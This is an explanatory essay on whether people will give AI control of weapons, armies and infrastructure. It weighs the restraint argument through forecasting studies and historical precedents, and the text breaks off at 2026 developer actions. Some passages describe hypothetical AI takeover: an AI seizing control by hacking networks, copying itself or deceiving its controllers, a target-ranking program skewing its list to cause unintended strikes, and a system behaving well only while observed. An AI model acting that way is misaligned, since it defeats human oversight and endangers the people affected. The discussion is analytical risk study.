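# Will people give AI control of weapons, armies and critical infrastructure?

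## What it means to give an AI control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images, rank targets and steer drones, and companies use it in the systems that supply power, money and communications. Some researchers fear that a future AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. Such an AI might need control of weapons or vital systems to do great harm. According to the restraint argument, people who recognise the danger will refuse to hand over that control, and their refusal will limit what any AI can do.

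"Handing over" control needs a definition because people might say a machine has control in quite different situations. An officer may switch a gun to automatic, a headquarters may gradually stop checking the lists its software produces, or an AI may break into a network that nobody gave it access to.

Much of the writing on "loss of control" never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. People can have control in this sense without commanding the AI itself. For example, a town controls its water supply if it can decide what it wants from its taps and reliably get it, whoever or whatever operates the valves. People can therefore keep control while delegating,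 which means giving a machine authority to act without a person approving each action. Delegation becomes a problem when they can no longer sense, decide or intervene well enough to get what they want.

### The stages of a decision

Soldiers divide the same loop into more steps. American officers speak of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and of a "kill chain" that runs from finding a target to striking it. In a simple five-stage version, a person or machine detects an object, identifies it, decides whether to attack, attacks, and assesses the result to inform the next decision.

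AI can take over any of these stages while a person keeps the final decision. Software can scan hours of video and pick out moving vehicles (detect), or label one of them a tank (identify). It can guide a missile through its last seconds of flight (act) and compare images from before and after to judge whether the tank burned (assess). In the deciding stage, decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend options, can rank twenty possible targets and leave a person only to accept or reject the first. The Pentagon's rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), class a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks, identifies and prioritises potential targets, times the shot and homes in, provided that an operator selects the target.

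The person at the end of such a chain chooses from what the software shows. If the software missed a tank, or labelled a bus as one, the error happened before the person began to decide. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that this ranking and filtering partly determine a decision even when the operator keeps full authority over it. It also warns that if commanders learn the effects of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it, they infer the outcome instead of observing it, and the error that led to the strike can also make it look correct.

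### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms commonly describe a person's role in an AI system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene in time.

One machine can often work in more than one of these ways. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a likely example, the Altius drone made by the American arms company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview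 with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop.

Suppose an invented drone of this type, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy. It carries a warhead, flies at 50 metres per second and patrols above a road. Its software picks out what it classes as an enemy armoured vehicle two kilometres away, so an attack would take 40 seconds. In 90 seconds the vehicle will reach a forest and disappear. An order to break off must leave the operator's console at least five seconds before impact, to allow for the radio link and the turn. (The vehicle's own movement would change these figures a little.)

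If the drone is set to keep a human in the loop, its software detects and identifies the vehicle, but an operator decides whether to attack it. The drone circles and sends her a request. She has 50 seconds to approve it, because a later attack would not arrive before the vehicle reaches the trees. If she does nothing, the vehicle gets away.

With the human on the loop, the software also chooses the target, and the drone begins its attack at once and alerts the operator, who decides only whether to overrule it. She has 35 seconds, not much less than before, but now the drone strikes if she does nothing. This difference matters more when she has more to watch. If four such drones alert her at the same moment, she has under nine seconds for each. When she can't keep up, attacks go ahead that she never examined, whereas an overloaded operator in the loop would lose targets instead.

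In the out-of-the-loop case, the drone has no working radio link, perhaps because the enemy is jamming it. The operator chose the search area, the type of target and the hours of operation before launch, and she cannot stop the attack once the software has picked a vehicle. Her last decision may be twenty minutes old, and the situation may have changed since. Just Security describes a related case, in which a swarm of drones is sent against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance flight saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation also approved a hunt for each tank.

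An autonomous weapon, as the Pentagon defines it and as the term is generally used, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The invented drone meets this definition at its second and third settings. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. These are the Pentagon's 2023 definitions. A presidential memorandum has since ordered an update, and Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the US defence secretary, dates that memorandum to 5 June 2026.

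Militaries have given machines control over force for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, since 1980. A sailor normally controls the Phalanx directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Giving this control to the kind of AI that people fear might turn against them is a further step. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, inside an autonomous weapon.

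Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American rules in 2023, would stop using terms like "human in the loop" for weapons. He argues that they imply continuous supervision, which ordinary guided missiles never had, since some can't be called back after launch. American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Horowitz's point is fair, and it is also a reason to examine official assurances closely, because a promise of human judgment is compatible with any of the drone's three settings.

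Commanders also don't have to choose one level of human control permanently. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that having a human in the loop provides legal clarity and control over escalation, while having a human on the loop lets the machine set the pace but leaves the human able to intervene. She recommends moving authority between such arrangements as the tempo and risk change. If armies follow this advice, whether a human is in the loop will change during a single battle.

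### Formal and effective control

The loop positions describe a person's place in the process, but not whether she can do anything useful there. She has formal control if she holds the legal or procedural right to decide. She has effective control if she has the information, time and ability to decide differently from the machine, and her decision takes effect.

At the drone's most cautious setting, the operator must approve every attack, so her formal control is complete. But her screen might show only a coloured box, the word "tank" and a confidence score, so that she has 50 seconds to decide but nothing else to check. Or the picture might be excellent, but ten requests arrive together and leave her five seconds for each. At the on-the-loop setting, she might see the error in time and press the stop button, but the signal might not reach the drone because its radio is jammed. *How Could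 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause human extinction, lists the same requirements: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for a state's control over its system, with five parts: how well the state understands the system, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit what happened. The ability to override carries the largest weight, 0.30. Time to intervene is measured from when an action becomes visible to the people responsible to when it becomes irreversible. A system scores 0 on this part if the two moments coincide and 1 if hours or more lie between them, so the drone's 35 seconds would presumably score near 0. The paper found no published study that had asked people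 to weigh these five parts against one another, and the total is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

Diplomats and campaigners more often speak of "meaningful human control", and the terms overlap. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses "meaningful" for the legal and moral side and "effective" for the operational side. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) includes an operational condition in "meaningful" control, requiring that the system give its operator enough time to understand the incoming information and decide. Horowitz reports that the American government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it suggests a degree of supervision that many existing weapons do not meet.

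Effective control, as defined above, means being able to decide differently, and someone who has it can still make a bad decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that an AI that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants machines only to inform such decisions in close ground combat, never to make them.

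People can also keep effective control without approving everything a system does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that limits on what the system may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can all preserve control. An operator "on the loop", who supervises one drone with a clear picture and 35 seconds to step in, may have more real control than an operator "in the loop", who must approve each action but has only a label to go on and five seconds to decide.

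People can also lose control through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. They may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists have studied the effect in many experiments. It can reduce human approval to a formality even when the person has enough information and time to judge the recommendation.

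### Taking control back

Some delegation is easy to revoke. A sailor who puts the Phalanx into automatic mode can switch it back after the attack, and the crew still knows how to direct the gun. Other delegation creates a dependence that is hard to undo, even though nobody has given up the right to take back control. Suppose a water company lets software run its pumps. In the first year, its engineers can return to manual operation within an hour. Ten years later, the experienced engineers have retired, the company has scrapped the old control panels, and the network has grown in ways that only the software can balance. The company can still switch the software off, but the city would lose its water.

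An organisation can keep the formal authority to shut an AI system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. Chin and colleagues describe two of the causes: people lose skills after relying on AI for a long time, and organisations cut staff because they assume AI will replace them. When a company or an army says that it can always turn a system off, a useful question is how it would keep operating afterwards.

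### Granted, drifted and seized control

One of the three ways a machine can gain control is by a grant, in which someone with authority deliberately hands over control by law, by order or by flipping a switch. Switching the Phalanx to automatic mode is an example, and so is the approval that senior Pentagon officials must give before the US military fields certain autonomous weapons. A grant has a date and a responsible person, and it usually has limits.

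Drifted control passes to a machine because people come to rely on it, while the rules stay the same. Annett and Giordano describe how this might happen in a headquarters. The software performs well, the pace of operations leaves less time to think, and operators question its output less, until a person who used to make decisions is only supervising them. They call the cognitive effects measurable but give no measurements, so their short essay is best read as describing a possible mechanism. Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that drift could also happen across a whole society, with economies, cultures and states each ceasing to respond to human preferences through many small steps.

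An AI seizes control when it takes control without permission, for example by breaking into a computer network, copying itself to machines its owners can't reach, or deceiving the people who control access. Much of the literature on AI catastrophe is about this kind of takeover. People disagree about whether an AI could do it, and whether it would first need to be given some power.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges can no longer do their work reliably even though no AI has replaced them.

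The routes can combine in a single system. A general staff might authorise a program to rank targets, and its officers might drift into approving whichever target it ranks first. If the program had goals of its own, it could then order its list to bring about attacks that no one meant to authorise. An investigator trying to establish when the staff gave the AI control would find only one signed order, for ranking targets.

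## The argument that people will refuse

An AI system starts out with no weapons, money or machinery, so someone has to give it access to them. A general who distrusts an AI system can refuse to connect it to missiles, and an electricity company can have people operate its switches. The restraint argument assumes that people will refuse in these ways, and more firmly as AI comes to look more dangerous.

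The argument can hold even if nobody fears an AI takeover. An officer who has never thought about one may still stop software from firing missiles, because software makes mistakes and she would have to answer for them. The argument can also hold if people let AI write code, run warehouses and steer drones, provided that they withhold the few powers with which it could do irreparable harm.

### Five premises

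The argument has five premises:

1. People will recognise the danger in time, before they have handed over more than they can take back.
2. Rivals will not force the issue by delegating first and leaving everyone else to follow or lose.
3. Those able to refuse will do so.
4. Human approval will be real control, effective as well as formal.
5. An AI denied control will stay limited in power.

Recognising the danger of giving AI control only helps if people do so early enough to refuse. Historians can check how long earlier societies took to restrict a technology after the first credible warnings, and whether they waited for a disaster. Laboratories can test whether AI systems show dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on them. The premise that people will recognise the danger in time would be doubtful if a system behaved well in every trial but badly once it had real authority, or if dependence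 built up so gradually that nobody faced a clear decision.

To judge the effect of rivalry, it is useful to study cases where a state or company held back while a competitor went ahead. Wartime practice may be better evidence than treaties, because an army that requires human approval in peacetime may drop that requirement once the enemy starts jamming its radio links.

Refusal also depends on particular people acting. Engineers can turn down a contract, soldiers can disobey an order, and legislators can withhold money. Researchers can find out how often they have done so and what happened next. If one company refuses to supply an army and a competitor signs the same contract a month later, the army still gets its system, even if the refusal was sincere.

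Psychologists can test how well people check a machine's recommendations by making some of them wrong and counting how many errors people catch. Records from real operations could also show how long operators spend on each decision and how often they refuse. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because the machine may usually be right.

Whether the last premise holds depends on how much control an AI could gain without permission, for instance by earning money or persuading people to act for it. If it could gain enough, refusing to grant it control would offer little protection.

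Restraint is enough to protect people only if all five premises, or something close to them, hold. If each premise has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The premises probably tend to hold or fail together, which would raise that figure. For example, one alarming accident could make people notice the danger, strengthen the resolve of those able to refuse, and make rivals more willing to agree on limits. Even if a premise fails, catastrophe isn't certain, because an AI that controls an army might have no goals that would lead it to misuse that control.

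### Pinker, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, makes a version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his defence of science and progress. He objects that stories of AI catastrophe assume people gifted enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. Pinker expects engineers to develop AI as they do other technologies, in steps, testing it before use and continually adjusting it for safety. He admits that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that is permanently on and tamper-proof, but says people should not build one.

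Pinker's contrast between gifted and foolish people is weaker if they are different people. One team may build a brilliant system, and a hurried ministry in another country may decide what to connect it to. His reply also doesn't cover a ministry that understands the risk but goes ahead because its enemy has.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a public exchange on Facebook in October 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. Russell thinks the standard way of building AI is unsafe because a machine that pursues a fixed goal has reason to resist being switched off. LeCun replied that only extraordinarily foolish people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He added that even such a machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine designed only to neutralise it would win if it had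 similar computing resources. Unlike Pinker in his remark about foolishness, LeCun was therefore also defending the premise that people could contain an AI that went wrong. But his main point is about which goals people give a machine, and a military could choose those goals carefully and still give the machine too many weapons.

The most developed version is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to turn a new method into products and then to change how they work. They also expect people to spend a growing part of their working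 lives controlling AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. A program might become the best military planner in history and still have no power to move a tank, if the general staff only lets it write plans. On this view, an extremely capable AI would not necessarily have much power, because people decide separately how much to give it.

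They also explain how people would make that decision well. An organisation gives a system important tasks only after the system has proved reliable in lesser ones. Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner shuts it down and has it redesigned, long before anyone considers letting it run a factory. This explains how the testing that Pinker trusts would work, since people would learn of the danger through many small failures.

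The mechanism would fail, though, if a system behaved well in the lesser tasks because it was being observed, then behaved differently once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this possibility as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. A larger gap for the question of weapons is that the essay sets military AI aside, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Much of the essay's case for caution comes from markets and regulators. The self-driving car company Cruise, for instance, lost its licence over safety and fell behind its competitor Waymo. A secret weapons programme has no customers to lose and may have no outside regulator.

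People can also dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe without trusting in human restraint. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without causing extinction or letting one state overpower all the others. Some supporters may be counting on people to refuse, but others doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to be so dangerous. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a low probability may likewise hold either belief.

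### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 forecasters were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

They began by forecasting alone. They then joined online teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, where they could discuss and revise their forecasts. In later stages, each group saw the other's arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts about biological disasters, participants typically spent dozens of hours taking part. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on the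 long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. These rewards encouraged effort, but someone can be good at guessing other people's opinions about AI without knowing anything about its future.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study from the institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

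Each team summarised its members' reasons, and several teams discussed whether humans would empower advanced AI. Forecasters who thought humans would not were often brief and confident. "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI," one team wrote. Another reported that its less worried members did not expect AI to get sole discretion over nuclear weapons or any other obvious means of causing a catastrophe, because people would be aware of the risks. Some forecasters expected regulation if and when AI became dangerous.

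Forecasters on the other side thought that people would hand over responsibility because it was efficient and convenient, and would end up with AI in charge of systems they needed to survive. One team expected armed forces to bring AI into decisions about a suspected nuclear attack to save time, in the mistaken belief that AI was less likely to launch by accident. Others doubted that people would see the danger clearly, because the threat is strange and people already have car accidents and cancer to worry about. Some added that if AI improved very suddenly, nobody would have time to react.

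These are short assertions about how institutions behave, and neither side backed them with much history. Most of the teams' arguments were instead about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2100 and how it could kill everyone. The question counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and several teams thought an AI would have no reason to hunt down people on remote islands. A forecaster could expect AI to take command of every army on Earth and still give a very low probability of extinction. The 0.38% figure is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters expected people to keep AI away from weapons.

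Rosenberg and colleagues also quote complaints from participants. One said that discussion in the teams declined over the months. Another said they had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single subject. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite camps met on video calls, summarised each other's views, and looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds.

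This time, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent expert opinion in general.

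One of the four main areas of dispute was how adequately society would respond. The sceptics expected AI's dangers to attract plenty of attention. One wrote that anything critical would be tested by its makers, by friendly hackers and by hostile ones, including those who work for governments. Another, under the alias Kim, wrote, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more everyone in the world will care." A third compared humanity to an immune system. He argued that people would respond if an AI did something bad, so a first disaster would not make a worse one much more likely. He also thought the worriers' high forecasts made him safer, because worried people take precautions.

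The concerned participants answered that international efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short, and that regulation usually comes years after problems first appear. They also expected financial and political pressure to push companies towards systems that act with less supervision. A company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

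Both sides argued from cases that prove less than they wanted. Nuclear weapons spread to several states despite treaties, but no state has used one in war since 1945, so either side can cite that history. A moderator mentioned self-driving cars, which regulators have slowed. But a car company needs permission to use public roads, while a defence ministry can often authorise itself.

Six of the concerned participants became less worried during the project, and three of these cited how seriously policymakers or the public took the danger after GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, came out that spring. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown had come to seem more likely. Asked about possible AI regulation by 2030, all eleven concerned participants said that it would reduce their estimate of the risk, as did six of the eleven sceptics. The other five sceptics would not have changed their forecasts.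 The concerned participants, who doubted that people would be cautious, seem to have given caution more weight in their forecasts than the sceptics, who expected it.

A conversation between two participants also supports this. Blake, a sceptic, raised the exchange between LeCun and Russell as a possible crux. He then said that current safeguards did not look sufficient to him and that he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. He suspected the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley, from the concerned side, could not see how this was consistent with Blake's forecast of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless developments nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for people.

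Sceptics often argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, so preventing any one of them would be enough. A concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. The same reply applies to the restraint argument, which depends on people noticing the danger, resisting their rivals, refusing, supervising properly and containing the AI they have refused to empower. The outcome depends on how likely each step is and whether people get a second chance when one fails, so neither side can settle the matter by counting steps.

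In the same study, the sceptics and the concerned gave almost the same chance (90% and 88%) that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics seem to have expected very capable AI to exist for centuries before it held that kind of power, a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction allows for. Restraint may be one reason, but some sceptics pointed out that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

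Even the sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40%.

### How the forecasts have fared

These forecasts are now several years old, and AI has moved faster than most of the forecasters expected. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) looked at four AI results, three on standard tests and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, and superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so that soon.

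Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a separate survey were mostly close, although they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

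Forecasters have since raised their expectations. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Respondents also forecast when AI would outperform top professionals across almost all non-physical work. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

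None of this refutes the claim that people will be careful, because that claim is about what people will do with AI, whenever it arrives. Someone in 1900 who badly underestimated how fast cars would go could still have been right that towns would set speed limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers against adopting their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not reason enough to reject that view.

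The tournament offers some evidence that the two questions are separate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how dangerous they thought AI was in the long run. After the tournament, participants also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that could fully substitute for human labour arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Assuming faster progress raised both groups' estimates but left a large gap between them, so most of their disagreement must have come from something other than speed.

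The speed of AI progress still affects whether people recognise the danger in time. Legislatures take years to pass laws, so a sceptic who expected decades of warning should be less confident if there are only a few years. The forecasters' record also suggests recognition can be slow. Superforecasters are unusually good at following the news and changing their minds, and those in the tournament had access to experts' arguments. If they were surprised by how fast AI improved, busy ministers and generals may be too.

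Forecasts of how people use AI are more relevant to restraint than forecasts of test scores, and their errors were smaller. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than in mathematics. But using AI to draft a letter is a far smaller step than letting it choose targets. The tournament questions resolved so far covered AI progress, clean energy, and nuclear and biological weapons, so they cannot show whether the forecasters were right about what armies would let AI control.

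## How people have reacted to dangerous technologies, AI included

To respond to a danger in time, people have to notice harm, trace it to the technology that causes it, and act before they depend on that technology. They may manage one step and fail at another. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made a lead additive for petrol. The cause was plain, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following May. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Exhaust fumes were also poisoning the public, but slowly, so the harm was much harder to trace. By the time scientists had demonstrated this harm, engines and refineries around the world relied on leaded fuel. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

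The restraint argument needs people to do better than that with AI. Sometimes they have done better with other technologies.

### Lasers, gas, mines and an airliner

By the late 1980s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and accidents had shown that the beams could injure the retina. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross brought doctors and weapons experts together to study lasers built to blind people. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering a blinding laser for sale. In October 1995, states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, though there had been no confirmed use of such a weapon in battle. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month.

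The ban is narrow, so governments could give up one weapon without giving up military lasers altogether. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, damage a sensor or dazzle someone temporarily, and the ban doesn't cover blindness that these uses cause by accident.

Governments tried to ban poison gas before its first large-scale use, and failed. In 1899, several powers renounced shells whose sole purpose was to spread it. In April 1915, the German army released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders instead of shells, and its enemies soon used gas too. A 1925 protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons, but many governments kept stocks and reserved the right to retaliate. During the Second World War, Japan used gas in China and the Nazis murdered people with it in camps, but the armies fighting in Europe largely kept it off the battlefield, partly because each side feared retaliation.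 A treaty that took effect in 1997 also banned possession and set up an inspectorate. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023.

Governments have still occasionally used gas. Iraq used it against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria used sarin and chlorine in its civil war, including after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Both governments knew what gas does, and used it on people who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas.

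Anti-personnel mines are a closer precedent for AI weapons. A mine's victim sets it off, so nobody decides at that moment to kill that person. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, but it permits a similar charge if a soldier watches for the target and detonates it. In effect, states agreed that a human must decide when to set off one class of weapon. They did so after the harm was obvious. In the mid-1990s, the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

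Five of them, all bordering Russia, have now left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said jointly that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also cited changes in the country's security. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

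These governments still seem to have understood what mines do to civilians, but they changed their minds about the treaty when they faced a greater danger. The treaty's exit rules also give a nervous government a reason to leave early, because withdrawal takes six months and a state that is at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war is over.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could override pilots and push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quickly identified the hazard and told pilots how to respond. That December, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.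 The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days.

Regulators identified the cause after the first crash but grounded the aircraft only after the second. They then kept it grounded for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. When the FAA cleared the MAX to return in November 2020, it required Boeing to limit the MCAS software rather than remove it. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts once instead of repeatedly, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

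| | What people gave up | How easily others could see cheating | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Little, since soldiers have many other ways to disable an enemy | Eye injuries would reveal widespread use, but secret development looks much like permitted laser work | Guns, temporary dazzlers, lasers aimed at sensors |
| Chemical weapons | Little against troops with masks and suits, more against unprotected people | Soil and blood samples can prove use, but ordinary chemical plants can hide production | Explosives, air power and, for a few states, nuclear weapons |
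| Anti-personnel mines | A cheap way to slow infantry along a long border | Victims and clearance teams find mines, often late, and stockpiles are easy to hide | Anti-vehicle mines, artillery, drones, charges that a soldier detonates |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Roughly $20 billion for Boeing, and cancelled flights for airlines | Almost anyone can see an airliner fly | Older 737s and Airbus aircraft |

Everyone knew the danger by the time each of these restrictions was in force, so awareness of it cannot explain why some held better than others. Part of the explanation is how much people needed what they gave up, which can change. Mines seemed expendable to Finland when it joined the mine ban treaty in 2012, but much less so after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

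### Grace's list

The four cases are a tiny sample, and Grace (2022) gives a longer list. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, argued that people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity should at least consider not building it. Many of her readers thought technological progress was unstoppable, but she replied that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became living babies went to prison.

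The list refutes the claim that people always build whatever is profitable or powerful. It cannot show how often they refrain, because Grace was looking for cases of restraint. A critic could just as easily list cases where people did not hold back. In 1899, the same diplomats who renounced gas shells agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but twelve years later Italian airmen bombed Libya. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first making the crews safe, but Germany and the United States both abandoned that rule in the Second World War.

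The opposite bias is also possible. Historians may miss many cases of restraint, or mistake their causes, because a weapon that a ministry quietly decided against leaves few records. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could take every weapon that governments formally tried to ban in the past 150 years and count how many bans survived a major war.

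It is also hard to tell whether restraint came from caution. Both high costs and fear held back nuclear power, and Grace wondered whether some of the weapons on her list were not very useful. Most of her cases also concern civilian work, where outside regulators have more say than they do over armies. Biologists' caution about DNA research is good evidence that experts can recognise a danger before a disaster, but weaker evidence about what generals will do.

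### What AI developers did in 2026

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading developer did. In 2026, the two leading American companies each slowed down more than once.

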